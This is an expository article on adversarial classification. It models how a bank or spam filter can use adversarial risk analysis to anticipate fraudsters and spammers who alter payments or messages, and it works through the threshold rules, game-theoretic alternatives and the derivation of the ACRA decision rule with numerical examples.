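# Adversarial classification with adversarial risk analysis: modelling a fraudster who tries to fool a classifier

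## The confrontation between a classifier and a fraudster

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with sorting items when somebody profits from having them sorted wrongly. Banks sort payments by amount, timing and destination, mail providers sort messages by their words, and antivirus firms sort programs by their instructions. Some of the items are malicious, and the people behind them can alter them until they pass. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method from decision analysis for advising the side that does the sorting. It models the opponent's move as the outcome of his own decision problem and puts probabilities on whatever the sorting side does not know about him, to forecast what he will do.

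The research literature describes two agents, a classifier (C, "she") and an attacker (A, "he"). The classifier is the bank or mail provider who receives an instance (one payment or message) and must assign it a class. Each instance has features x and a true class y, either malicious (+) or innocent (−). The attacker, who is the fraudster in payment examples, applies an attack a that changes the features to x' = a(x), and the classifier sees only x'.

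*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies adversarial risk analysis (ARA) to classification against an adversary, with fraud detection as the motivating example. A fraudster who learns that very large transactions are likely to set off an alarm starts sending smaller ones more often.

That simple change undermines the assumption, common to nearly all classifiers, that data in operation follow the same distribution as the training data. The assumption is reasonable for tumours, which do not change in response to a classifier, but fraudsters do react. Their reaction differs from the ordinary drift of data over time because it moves malicious instances towards the feature values that the model has learned to classify as legitimate.

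British payment statistics partly fit this account. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of cases rose from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, while total losses fell from £618 million to £595 million. UK Finance says criminals have moved towards many small thefts, and it credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss.

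The consumer organisation Which? offers as one possible explanation that fraudsters chose smaller sums to escape detection, but this is harder to establish. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) attributes the falling values partly to security systems catching problems earlier. The figures may also reflect a selection effect, because they count only cases in which somebody lost money. If banks became better at blocking large payments, the average would fall even if fraudsters had not changed their behaviour.

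*A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) provides evidence that fraudsters deliberately evade detection. It describes a Florida ring that trained its recruits to avoid triggering bank alerts. An analyst thought the ring had been "guarding the wrong door". This matters for modelling because a fraudster acts on what he believes about the detection system, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

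### From probabilities to decisions

Classification has two stages, which Naveiro and colleagues call inference and decision. In the first, the classifier uses past instances of known class to learn p_C(y | x), her probability that an instance with features x belongs to class y. In the second, she chooses a class y_C. Her utility u_C(y_C, y) is a number that expresses how good it is for her to say y_C when the truth is y, and she picks the class with the highest expected utility, that is, the highest average utility when each possible truth counts in proportion to its probability:

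c(x) = the y_C that maximises u_C(y_C, +) p_C(+ | x) + u_C(y_C, −) p_C(− | x)

Suppose a bank has the following utilities (the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter).

| The bank's decision | Payment is fraudulent (+) | Payment is innocent (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Block it (say +) | 0 | −4 |
| Accept it (say −) | −20 | 1 |

If p is the probability of fraud, blocking has expected utility −4(1 − p), and accepting has −20p + (1 − p). Blocking is better when 20p > 5(1 − p), which means p > 0.2. So this bank should block a payment if, by its own estimate, the chance of fraud exceeds one in five, even when the payment is probably honest.

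The general rule has the same form. Let f = u_C(−, −) − u_C(+, −) be the cost of a false alarm compared with the right decision, and let m = u_C(+, +) − u_C(−, +) be the corresponding cost of missed fraud. The classifier says "malicious" when

p_C(+ | x) > f / (f + m)

In the table f is 5 and m is 20. If both errors are equally bad, as they are under the common "0-1 utility" (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), the threshold is one half and she names the more probable class. Spam filters need a threshold above one half, since users mind losing a letter more than receiving an unwanted advertisement. Naveiro and colleagues set the utilities in one experiment at 1 for any correct answer, −1 for spam that gets through and −10 for a legitimate message marked as spam. By the rule above, the filter should reject a message only if the probability of spam exceeds 11/13, or about 0.85.

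A fraudster who sends smaller payments may gain in two ways. A smaller payment looks more innocent, which lowers p. Missing it also costs the bank less, so a bank that let m depend on the amount would have a higher threshold for small payments than for large ones.

### Learning the probabilities

One way to obtain p_C(+ | x) is to learn how common each class is, how often the features x turn up within each class, and then to combine these with Bayes' rule:

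p_C(+ | x) = p_C(x | +) p_C(+) / [p_C(x | +) p_C(+) + p_C(x | −) p_C(−)]

In a hypothetical example, a first filter has set aside 100 payments for a closer look, and 20 of them are fraudulent. In the bank's past data, 80% of fraudulent payments were large, compared with 10% of innocent ones. The classifier therefore expects 16 large fraudulent payments and 8 large innocent ones, so a large payment is fraudulent with probability 16/24, or about 0.67. She also expects 4 small fraudulent payments and 72 small innocent ones, so a small payment is fraudulent with probability 4/76, or about 0.05. If she blocks payments whose probability of fraud is above 0.2, she blocks the large ones and accepts the small ones.

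Real instances have many features, and the possible combinations soon outnumber the examples in any data set. An email described by the presence or absence of 54 words can take 2^54 forms. Naive Bayes, a standard method in spam filtering, avoids this problem by treating the features as independent within each class. The probability p_C(x | +) is then a product of 54 probabilities, one for each word, and each can be estimated by counting in the training data. The method is called "naive" because the independence assumption is usually false.

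A classifier of this kind is generative, because it models how features are distributed within each class. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or most neural networks, learns p_C(y | x) directly and doesn't model the features. According to a taxonomy of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), most models now used for prediction are discriminative. Some methods don't produce probabilities. Support vector machines, for instance, map features straight to a class, and *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) recommends calibrating their output into probabilities before applying the decision rule.

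The distinction between generative and discriminative classifiers matters more than usual when there is an attacker. If he alters only malicious instances, he changes the distribution of features among those instances but not among innocent ones. A generative classifier has a separate term for each distribution, so it is clear which one needs correcting. A discriminative classifier combines the two, so the correction has to be made in another way.

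### What an attack does to the decision

Two error rates measure a classifier's performance. The false positive rate is the share of innocent instances that she declares malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious instances that she lets through. The bank in the example blocks 8 of 80 innocent payments, a false positive rate of 10%, and misses 4 of 20 frauds, a false negative rate of 20%. The bank's total utility over the 100 payments is −40.

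Now suppose the fraudster replaces each of his large payments with a single small one, to keep the count simple. The false positive rate stays at 10%, because the innocent payments haven't changed. The false negative rate rises to 100%, and total utility falls to −360. The bank still inconveniences eight honest customers with large payments, but it no longer catches any fraud.

Suppose next that she learns exactly what he has done. Every large payment is now innocent, and a small one is fraudulent with probability 20/92, or about 0.22, which is just over her threshold. Her best rule is to accept the large payments and block the small ones. This raises her utility to −280, but she should not announce the rule, because the fraudster would go back to large payments.

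The bank's best rule depends on the share of large frauds that the fraudster will make small, which the bank does not know. In this example, the original rule remains the best one until that share passes seven eighths. Ignoring the fraudster amounts to setting the share at zero, while assuming the worst sets it at one and may harm the bank more than the fraudster would. Dalvi and co-authors, who started the field in 2004, derived the attacker's behaviour from a game in which each side knows the other's utilities and probabilities. ARA instead assigns probabilities to that behaviour.

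These probabilities are awkward to calculate directly, so ARA estimates them by Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst draws values for the fraudster's unknown gains, costs and beliefs from probability distributions, works out his best attack for those values, and repeats this many times. If he switches to small payments in 300 draws out of 1,000, the estimate is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.014. Four times as many draws would halve the standard error but would not correct for poorly chosen distributions.

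In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tested a naive Bayes spam filter on a public collection of 4,601 real emails, then let a simulated attacker add at most one word typical of legitimate mail to each spam message. Accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. The false negative rate rose from 19% to 50% while the false positive rate did not change, the same pattern as in the toy example.

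Discriminative models are no safer. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) trained a regression model to distinguish trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs using 76 yes-or-no features. The model was right 69% of the time on unaltered programs, 53% when an attacker could disguise one feature, and 42% when the attacker could disguise four.

In both studies, the researchers generated the attacks by solving the decision problem of an attacker whose aims they had specified. The results therefore measure how vulnerable an unprotected classifier is to that attacker, not how successful real spammers or malware authors are. Real attackers may well be less thorough, or may use tricks that the simulation leaves out.

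### Types of attack

One way attacks differ is in when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for example by adding mislabelled messages to the data from which a spam filter learns. In an evasion attack, he alters the instances that the trained system classifies. The fraudster who makes smaller payments is using an evasion attack.

Attacks also differ in aim. In an integrity attack, the attacker wants particular wrong answers, such as a fraudulent payment classified as legitimate. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the system useless to everyone, for instance by causing so many errors that the operator switches it off. NIST adds privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. The two classifications overlap, since poisoning can be used to attack integrity or availability.

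The terminology for attacks is not settled. Naveiro and colleagues and Gallego and colleagues say "exploratory" where most authors now say "evasion", whereas Rios Insua and colleagues use "exploratory" for attacks on privacy. The ARA papers also use "integrity" more narrowly than NIST does, to mean that the attacker alters only malicious instances.

The basic ARA model assumes an evasion attack, aimed at integrity in this narrow sense, and assumes that the same attack on the same features always yields the same x'. A spammer who adds a word to his message knows what the filter will receive, but a fraudster who works through recruits may not, because they can get the amount or the timing wrong. The model leaves out such errors.

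These assumptions simplify the classifier's task a good deal. Since the attacker has not touched the training data, the classifier can use them to estimate how common each class is and how the features are distributed within it before any attack. Innocent instances reach her unaltered. She only needs to model how the attacker turns a malicious x into the x' that she observes.

Of the three, the assumption of clean training data is probably the hardest to satisfy in payments. A bank's records of past fraud come from years in which fraudsters were already adapting to earlier detection systems, so behaviour the classifier treats as unaltered may include old evasions. Fraud labels can also arrive late. UK Finance points out that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, and until they report it, their payments remain labelled as legitimate. In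 the same report, UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small, ordinary-looking payments that make later, larger ones harder to detect. A model trained on such records would learn to treat this pattern, which the fraudster created, as harmless.

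## Choosing what to assume about the opponent

To allow for attacks, a classifier needs a model of how the attacker turns a malicious x into the x' that she sees. She can treat the situation as a game and work out the best moves for both sides at once. Or she can forecast what the attacker will do and choose only her own best decision given that forecast.

Game-theoretic models came first in this field. They usually assume common knowledge, meaning that both agents know each other's utilities and probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. This is a strange assumption for fraud detection, because fraudsters hide what they want and banks hide how they screen payments. But it gives the classifier a definite prediction of the attack.

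### One round of the game

The first model comes from Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*. The classifier begins by training naive Bayes on clean data, as though nobody were trying to fool her. On a logarithmic scale, naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature:

log [p(+ | x) / p(− | x)] = log [p(+) / p(−)] + Σ_i log [p(x_i | +) / p(x_i | −)]

She labels a message "malicious" when its total exceeds log(f/m), which is the earlier threshold f/(f + m) written as log-odds. A message's gap is the amount by which its total exceeds this threshold.

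The attacker then looks for the set of changes that closes the gap while reducing his payoff least. Suppose a spam message has a gap of 2. Adding "meeting" lowers the total by 1.2, "thesis" by 0.9 and "regards" by 0.5, and each added word reduces his payoff by 1. He adds the first two if getting the message through is worth more than 2 to him. Otherwise, or if the message already passes, he leaves it unchanged. When some changes reduce his payoff more than others, the search becomes a version of the knapsack problem (choosing items to fill a bag of limited size), which is hard in general. Dalvi and colleagues round the log odds and solve it by dynamic programming, to any desired precision.

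Finally the classifier replies. Because she knows the attacker's costs and gains, she can work out which original messages he would have turned into the one in front of her, and she corrects the malicious term accordingly:

p_A(x' | +) = the sum of p(x | +) over every x that the attacker would turn into x'

The sum includes x' itself if the fraudster would have left it unchanged. The innocent term stays the same. The bank in the earlier example made the same correction once it learned he had switched to small payments. Dalvi's classifier makes it by deduction, without having to observe the switch.

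Dalvi and colleagues tried this on two collections of email. The larger, Ling-Spam, holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. One simulated spammer lost 1 unit of utility for each word he added, another lost 0.1 for each added character, and a third lost 1 for each word he replaced with a synonym. Each gained 20 when a spam message got through, so he could change at most 20 words or add at most 200 characters without a net loss. The filter's utilities were 1 for a correct answer, −1 for missed spam and, in the results below, −10 for a blocked legitimate message.

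| Attack on Ling-Spam | Spam missed by naive Bayes (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter undid almost all the damage from added words and characters, but less of the damage from synonyms. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages than naive Bayes, none in most runs compared with two. This is because a spammer who can disguise a message seldom sends it undisguised, so a message that looks like ordinary spam is more likely to be a legitimate one that happens to use similar wording.

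However, the filter used the spammer's actual costs and gains, so these figures describe a classifier who is exactly right about her opponent. Her method depends on this more than the table shows. A spammer who minimises his costs adds only the words he needs, so removing any one of them would make naive Bayes block the message again. The classifier looks for messages with this property. But a spammer who is unsure where the threshold lies might add an extra word or two, so that removing any single word makes no difference. The classifier then finds no original that would have led to his message, and she judges it as if it were unaltered.

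### Why they stopped there

Dalvi and colleagues considered solving the game fully by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They proved that one always exists in a restricted case, where each alteration either lowers the adversary's utility by one unit or is impossible. But both sides would need to know the exact probability of every possible instance to find it. In general the search is hopeless, because a classifier may put each possible message in either class. If a filter checks whether each of 54 words is present, there are 2^(2^54) classifiers to compare.

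Another reason was that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally. They thought this highly unrealistic here, and standard game theory gives no guidance on what to do when the assumption fails.

"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) gives each side one move. The attacker knows every parameter of the classifier's model but believes the classifier is unaware of him, and the classifier responds to an attacker who believes this. Dalvi et al. conceded that in practice the two sides are unlikely to know each other's parameters, though they thought each could make a rough guess.

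When Dalvi and colleagues ran more rounds of the contest in which spammers add words, the two sides did not reach a stable outcome, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. Once spammers adopted certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped those words, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail.

### What the attacker can find out

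Dalvi's spammer knows the filter's probabilities exactly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could learn by experiment. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and he can send test messages to an account behind the filter. He starts from the message that passes and moves it towards the spam he wants to send. At each step he removes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one, and he keeps the step only if the message still gets through.

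Lowd and Meek proved that this works well against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. When features are yes-or-no and every change counts equally, the attacker makes at most twice the smallest possible number of changes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

They then trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and gave the attacker only a list of English words. With 1,000 common words, the median disguise against naive Bayes took 34 changes and 25,000 test messages, compared with 23 changes and 261,000 test messages with a 23,000-word dictionary. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible, and none needed more than 50% extra. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs in which the attacker never found a first word that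 changed the verdict.

An attacker who starts out ignorant can therefore do nearly as well as one who knows everything, if he risks little by testing the classifier. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, showed more generally that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently copy it. Whether he can see enough depends on the kind of attack. A spammer can send 25,000 test messages, but a card fraudster may lose a card or an account with every failed test, and will probably have to act on much rougher knowledge of the classifier.

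All this concerns only what the attacker knows about the classifier. To predict his attack, the defender also needs information about his costs and gains.

### Equilibrium and worst-case answers

The bank with 100 payments shows what the main alternatives require. Sixteen of its 20 frauds start out large, and the fraudster can make any share of these small. Suppose a small payment that gets through is worth a quarter as much to him as a large one, and a blocked payment is worth nothing.

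In a Nash equilibrium, the fraudster makes exactly seven eighths of his payments small, because at that share the bank cannot gain by changing its rule. The bank has to decide at random and accept large payments a quarter as often as small ones, so that he cannot gain by changing the share. It could accept all the small payments and 25% of the large ones, or 40% and 10%, or block everything. Its utility is −320 in each case, but in other games the choice of equilibrium matters, and the theory often gives no way to make it. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, count this among the standard criticisms of game theory, since each side may settle on a different equilibrium.

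Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, studied a fuller game in which the attacker weighs the reward from an attack against the cost of detection. They found that the defender must again randomise, and that the attacker should mostly imitate normal behaviour, but only the patterns that bring him the most reward. They also criticised Dalvi's model for letting each side adapt only once.

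In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) has the classifier move first. If the bank commits to accepting every small payment and just over a quarter of the large ones, the fraudster does best to leave his large payments as they are, and the bank's utility is about −110. That is far better than −320, but the bank has to know what the fraudster gains. If a small payment is actually worth half as much to him as a large one, he makes all his payments small and the bank's utility falls to about −350. The fraudster doesn't need to know the bank's utilities, because he can see what it has done.

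Bayesian games, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, allow players to be unsure of each other's utilities and beliefs. Each player has a private "type" that fixes his own, and the players share a common prior, a probability distribution over the types that both of them know. The bank might give probability 0.6 to a fraudster who values small payments at a quarter and 0.4 to one who values them at a half. But the fraudster would have to know these figures, and the bank would have to know that he did, so the model still assumes common knowledge of the prior. In related work, Naveiro and colleagues found only one attempt to relax common knowledge in this way, and it dealt with regression.

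Worst-case (minimax) defence requires no assumptions about the attacker's aims. The defender lists what the attacker can do and picks the rule whose worst result is least bad. Adversarial training takes this approach by fitting a model to the most damaging alterations within a set limit. For the bank, one worst-case rule is to block every payment. The table compares this rule with the others.

| The bank's rule | Utility if no large frauds become small | If 30% do | If all do |
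|---|---|---|---|
| Block large, accept small | −40 | −136 | −360 |
| Accept small and a quarter of large | −110 | −182 | −350 |
| Block everything | −320 | −320 | −320 |
| Accept large, block small | −600 | −504 | −280 |

Compared with the original rule in the first row, blocking everything saves the bank 40 if the fraudster always reacts and costs it 280 if he never does. Dritsoula and colleagues call the worst-case assumption overly pessimistic in practice. It makes more sense where a single miss would be catastrophic, or where the defender has no idea what the attacker wants. A bank has years of fraud records, which give it some idea of what fraudsters want.

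### Advice to one side

The bank can also base its rule on a forecast of the fraudster's behaviour, as in the middle column of the table. If it expects him to change 30% of his large payments, it should keep its original rule. It needs a reason to believe the 30% figure, but it doesn't have to find an equilibrium or guard against the worst case.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player in any game should put her own probabilities on the other side's moves and maximise her expected utility, as she would when facing any other uncertainty. These subjective probabilities express her degree of belief, and another well-informed person might set them differently. Kadane and Larkey noted that, under this approach, it matters less whether one side's gain equals the other's loss and more whether they meet once or many times. This attention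 to repeated play suits fraud detection, where past attacks are evidence about the next one. Howard Raiffa argued in the same year for advising one party based on how the others are likely to behave.

Neither approach included a procedure for obtaining the probabilities. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) set out to provide one in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, for use in counterterrorism and competition between companies. Conventional risk analysis treats a threat as a chance event, so it does not account for how a terrorist or a rival firm responds to precautions. ARA still analyses the problem from one side's point of view, but it also models the opponent's own decision problem.

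In classification, the fraudster's decision depends on what he gains if a malicious instance passes, how much money or effort each alteration takes, and how likely he thinks the classifier is to catch it. The defender derives a probability for each possible attack from her uncertainty about these factors. Neither has to know the other's utilities, and their beliefs can differ.

The defender may also be unsure how the fraudster makes decisions. Banks and colleagues call this concept uncertainty and distinguish it from chance in the outcome and from ignorance of the opponent's aims, resources and beliefs. The defender could assign a probability of one third to each of three possibilities: that the fraudster seeks an equilibrium, that he does not think strategically, and that he responds to a non-strategic defender.

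Common knowledge is a special case. If the classifier were certain of everything in the attacker's problem, each of her attack probabilities would be 0 or 1, and *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* points out that her rule would reduce to Dalvi's formula. When the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a spammer who pads his message with extra words no longer gets through automatically, as long as she allowed for a spammer who is unsure of the threshold.

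ARA differs less from Bayesian games than some of its advocates imply. Banks and colleagues show that the two methods recommend the same decision when the attacker sees the defender's move before choosing his own, and that a "type" in the Bayesian game is one draw of the attacker's unknown utilities and beliefs. The recommendations can differ when attacker and defender move without seeing each other's choice.

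According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), ARA needs only n − 1 probability distributions in a simultaneous game among n players, while a Bayesian game needs n(n − 1). For a bank and one fraudster, that means one distribution instead of two, but building it may require guesses about the fraudster's gains, costs and view of the bank.

### The objection from game theory

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. The economist Roger Myerson put the difficulty more concretely in 1991, in a passage that Wang (2011) quotes in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*. To forecast what the fraudster will do, the bank imagines itself in his place. But he is trying to predict what the bank will do, which depends on its forecast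 of him. Because this reasoning is circular, Myerson concluded that the bank would have to work out its own decision and the fraudster's together.

The example partly supports him. A fraudster who ignores the bank keeps his payments large, so the bank blocks large ones. A fraudster who expects this makes all his payments small, so the bank blocks small ones. A fraudster who expects that keeps them large, and the cycle repeats. The reasoning stops going in circles only at seven eighths. A bank contradicts itself if it forecasts 30%, blocks large payments and also believes that every fraudster knows its rule and responds to it perfectly.

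A Bayesian would reply that the bank need not believe this. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, summarises Kadane and Larkey's argument that whether the other players are rational, and whether they think the decision maker is rational, are empirical questions, as is what they want. Rational players need not reach an equilibrium. The 30% forecast might reflect a consistent belief that seven in ten large frauds come from people who pay no attention to the bank's rule and three in ten from people who have worked it out.

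ARA often organises beliefs about the opponent by level-k thinking, an idea from experimental economics. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. If that holds for fraudsters, the analyst needs to model only a few levels. Most of those experiments were not about crime, though, and a professional ring that trains recruits to avoid bank alerts may reason further than laboratory volunteers.

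The complaint that the probabilities are arbitrary is harder to dismiss. Banks and colleagues advise stopping the chain of "he thinks that she thinks" where information runs out, and putting a non-informative distribution, meant to favour no value over another, on whatever remains. This is a convention that can affect the answer, and how much depends on the problem. In the example, the original rule is best whenever the expected share of fraudsters who switch is below seven eighths, so a bank torn between 10% and 60% does not need to decide between them. Near seven eighths, a small change in the expected share can change which rule is best, but the choice matters little because all the rules have nearly the same expected utility. The serious mistake is an estimate that is far off, such as expecting 30% when every fraudster switches.

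That mistake becomes more likely the longer a rule stays in place. Fraudsters who can test the rule as easily as Lowd and Meek's spammer will not remain at 30%, and a forecast based on last year's frauds will lag behind them. Harsanyi accepted that game theory could help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect each other to be completely rational. Where testing is easy and the same people keep coming back, a bank has good reason to assign more probability to the fraudster who has worked out its rule.

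## Writing down the classifier's decision

Suppose the classifier has already assigned a probability to each attack the attacker might make on each malicious instance. She still has to use these probabilities to classify the instance she observes. Naveiro and colleagues derive a rule for doing so, which is the ordinary classification rule with one probability replaced. They call the method ACRA, for adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis.

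### Who decides what, and what each of them sees

The derivation starts from an influence diagram with two agents. Squares stand for decisions, circles for uncertain quantities and hexagons for utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it. Any other arrow shows what a quantity depends on.

Nobody controls the true class y, and the features x depend on it. The attacker sees both x and y, since he knows what his own payments look like and which of them are fraudulent, and he chooses the attack a. Together, x and a determine x', the only features the classifier sees. She chooses the verdict y_C. Her utility depends on her verdict and the true class. The attacker's utility depends on both of these and on the attack, because he spends money or effort on alterations.

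If the bank loses more on larger payments, the diagram needs one more arrow, from x' to the bank's utility. This barely changes the method, because the bank sees x' before it decides and can use the utilities for that amount.

Koller and Milch (2001) introduced diagrams of this kind in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They say that one decision relies on another when a player cannot choose well without knowing how the other player decides. In one of their examples, one player looks at a card and bets, and the other sees the bet but not the card. The second player learns little from the bet unless he knows how the first bets on good and bad cards. The classifier is in the same position when she sees x'. The attacker's decision also relies on hers, since his utility depends on her verdict, so the diagram contains the circle that Myerson objected to.

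Koller and Milch also show how to remove one agent's decision from the diagram. If the analyst fixes a probability for each of the agent's actions, given what the agent knows, the agent's square becomes a circle, like any other uncertain quantity. They use this step to search for equilibria. In ACRA, the probabilities are the classifier's own beliefs about the attacker, and once she has put them in, she faces a one-person decision problem.

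### The five inputs

The classifier needs the following:

1. The class probabilities p_C(+) and p_C(−), which she estimates from clean training data.
2. The clean feature distributions p_C(x | +) and p_C(x | −), which she gets by training a generative classifier on the same data.
3. The effect of an attack, p_C(x' | a, x). Because the same attack on the same features always has the same result, this is 1 if a(x) = x' and 0 otherwise.
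4. Her utilities u_C(y_C, y), which she has to judge for herself.
5. The attack probabilities p_C(a | x, y), which require a model of the opponent.

She also has to list the attacks possible on each instance. From this list she works out the originating set O(x'), which contains every x that some feasible attack could have turned into x'. It always includes x' itself, because the attacker may do nothing. If a spammer can add at most one word, and a message contains ten words that the filter checks, the set has eleven members: the message as it stands and the ten versions with one of those words missing.

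The set of possible original messages matters as much as their probabilities. If the classifier considers only added words and the spammer uses synonyms, the set omits his original message, so she has given it a probability of zero. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* suggests including every x within some distance of x'. That protects her against attacks she did not think of, but the set soon becomes so large that summing over it takes a lot of computation.

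The first input rests on ACRA's assumption that the attacker can change what malicious instances look like but not how many there are. This doesn't fit the example of smaller payments, because a fraudster who splits a large payment changes both. Suppose he splits 8 of the 16 large frauds in the bank example into three small ones each. There are then 28 frauds among 100 small payments, and at the old cost per missed fraud the bank should block small payments, since 0.28 is above its threshold of 0.2. If the bank expected each of those 8 frauds to become only one small payment, it would count 12 frauds among 84 small payments, or 0.14, and accept small payments. Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish attackers who alter instances from "structural" attackers, who change features of the problem such as the proportion of spam. The fraudster who splits payments does both, so the bank would have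 to forecast p_C(+) as well.

### Deriving the rule

Write X for the original features and X' for the features that the classifier receives. As *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) sets out, a classifier who is unaware of the attacker uses p_C(y | X = x'), the probability of class y if the instance looked like this from the start. An aware classifier uses p_C(y | X' = x'), the probability of class y if it looks like this now. Her expected utility from the verdict y_C is

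u_C(y_C, +) p_C(+ | X' = x') + u_C(y_C, −) p_C(− | X' = x')

By Bayes' rule, p_C(y | X' = x') equals p_C(y) p_C(X' = x' | y) divided by p_C(X' = x'). The divisor is the same whichever verdict she gives, so she can drop it and maximise

u_C(y_C, +) p_C(+) p_C(X' = x' | +) + u_C(y_C, −) p_C(−) p_C(X' = x' | −)

The clean data supply p_C(+) and p_C(−). They do not supply p_C(X' = x' | +), the probability that a malicious instance reaches her as x', because the attacker has had his turn in between. She therefore adds up all the ways in which it could have happened:

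p_C(X' = x' | y) = Σ_{x in O(x')} Σ_a p_C(x' | a, x) p_C(a | x, y) p_C(x | y)

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. An instance of class y starts out with features x, the attacker chooses a, and a turns x into x'. The factor for the last step leaves out y because, in the diagram, the class affects x' only through x and a (Naveiro Flores, 2020, *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático*).

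Since p_C(x' | a, x) is 1 for attacks that turn x into x' and 0 for the rest, the inner sum keeps only the former. Let p_C(x → x' | x, y) be their total probability. This is the attack probability that the classifier actually uses, and the expression becomes

p_C(X' = x' | y) = Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x → x' | x, y) p_C(x | y)

For innocent instances it simplifies further. The attacker leaves them alone, so an innocent instance that arrives as x' must have been x' all along. Every term but one disappears, and what remains is p_C(x' | −), the clean probability of x' among innocent instances. The ACRA rule is then

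c(x') = the y_C that maximises u_C(y_C, +) p_C(+) Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x → x' | x, +) p_C(x | +) + u_C(y_C, −) p_C(−) p_C(x' | −)

### The threshold

With two classes, the rule reduces to comparing one number with another. Call the sum S(x'). As before, let f be what a false alarm costs compared with the right decision and m what a missed malicious instance costs. Subtracting the expected utility of saying "innocent" from that of saying "malicious" leaves m p_C(+) S(x') − f p_C(−) p_C(x' | −). So long as m is positive, she should declare the instance malicious when

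S(x') = Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x → x' | x, +) p_C(x | +) > t

where

t = f p_C(−) p_C(x' | −) / [m p_C(+)]

The threshold t varies with x' and is high for features that are common among innocent instances. It doesn't depend on the attacker. S(x') contains all of the classifier's uncertainty about him.

We can check this on the bank example, where f is 5, m is 20, and one payment in five is fraudulent. For a small payment, the clean probability among innocent payments is 0.9, so t = (5 × 0.8 × 0.9) / (20 × 0.2) = 0.9. If the fraudster makes a large payment small with probability s, then S is 0.2 + 0.8s, which exceeds 0.9 when s is above seven eighths, so the bank should block small payments above that value. For a large payment, t is 0.1 and S is 0.8(1 − s), so the bank should stop blocking large payments at seven eighths too. The two thresholds are the same only because f p_C(−) equals m p_C(+)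 here. If these products differed, there would be a range of s in which the bank accepts everything or blocks everything.

Sometimes she can decide without forecasting what the fraudster will do. S(x') cannot exceed the total clean probability of the originals in the set, which is 1 for a small payment. If a missed fraud cost the bank 15 instead of 20, t would be 1.2, which is above that maximum, so the bank should accept small payments whatever the fraudster does.

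For each malicious instance x, the attack probabilities add up to 1 over all possible results, so a classifier who becomes more suspicious of small payments must become less suspicious of large ones.

### Two limits

If there is no attacker, every malicious instance stays as it is. The probability of doing nothing is 1, S(x') becomes p_C(x' | +), and the condition turns into

p_C(+) p_C(x' | +) / [p_C(−) p_C(x' | −)] > f / m

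This is the ordinary rule, from which Dalvi and colleagues also start.

At the other extreme, under common knowledge, every attack probability is 0 or 1, so S(x') is the total clean probability of the originals that the fraudster would certainly turn into x'.

A classifier who is certain that the spammer disguises a message whenever it is profitable can let obvious spam through. Suppose a message is 1,000 times as common in clean spam as in legitimate mail, and the spammer could have disguised it at a profit. The formula of Dalvi and colleagues assumes that he would have done so, so S(x') is zero and the filter lets the message through. A classifier who leaves a 5% chance that he did not bother multiplies the clean spam probability by 0.05. The message is then still 50 times as likely to be spam as legitimate if the two classes are equally common. She blocks it, because 50 exceeds f/m, which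 is 5.5 with the utilities from the earlier spam experiments. Allowing for that chance does her little harm if the spammer is as thorough as the game theorist expects, and it protects her against careless spammers.

### When the attacker can see the rule

ACRA chooses the best classification for each x' separately, holding the attack probabilities fixed. This is correct if the attacker acts on a belief about the classifier's rule and she cannot change that belief. If he can observe the rule and respond to it, the approach fails, because changing how she classifies small payments then changes how many large payments are fraudulent.

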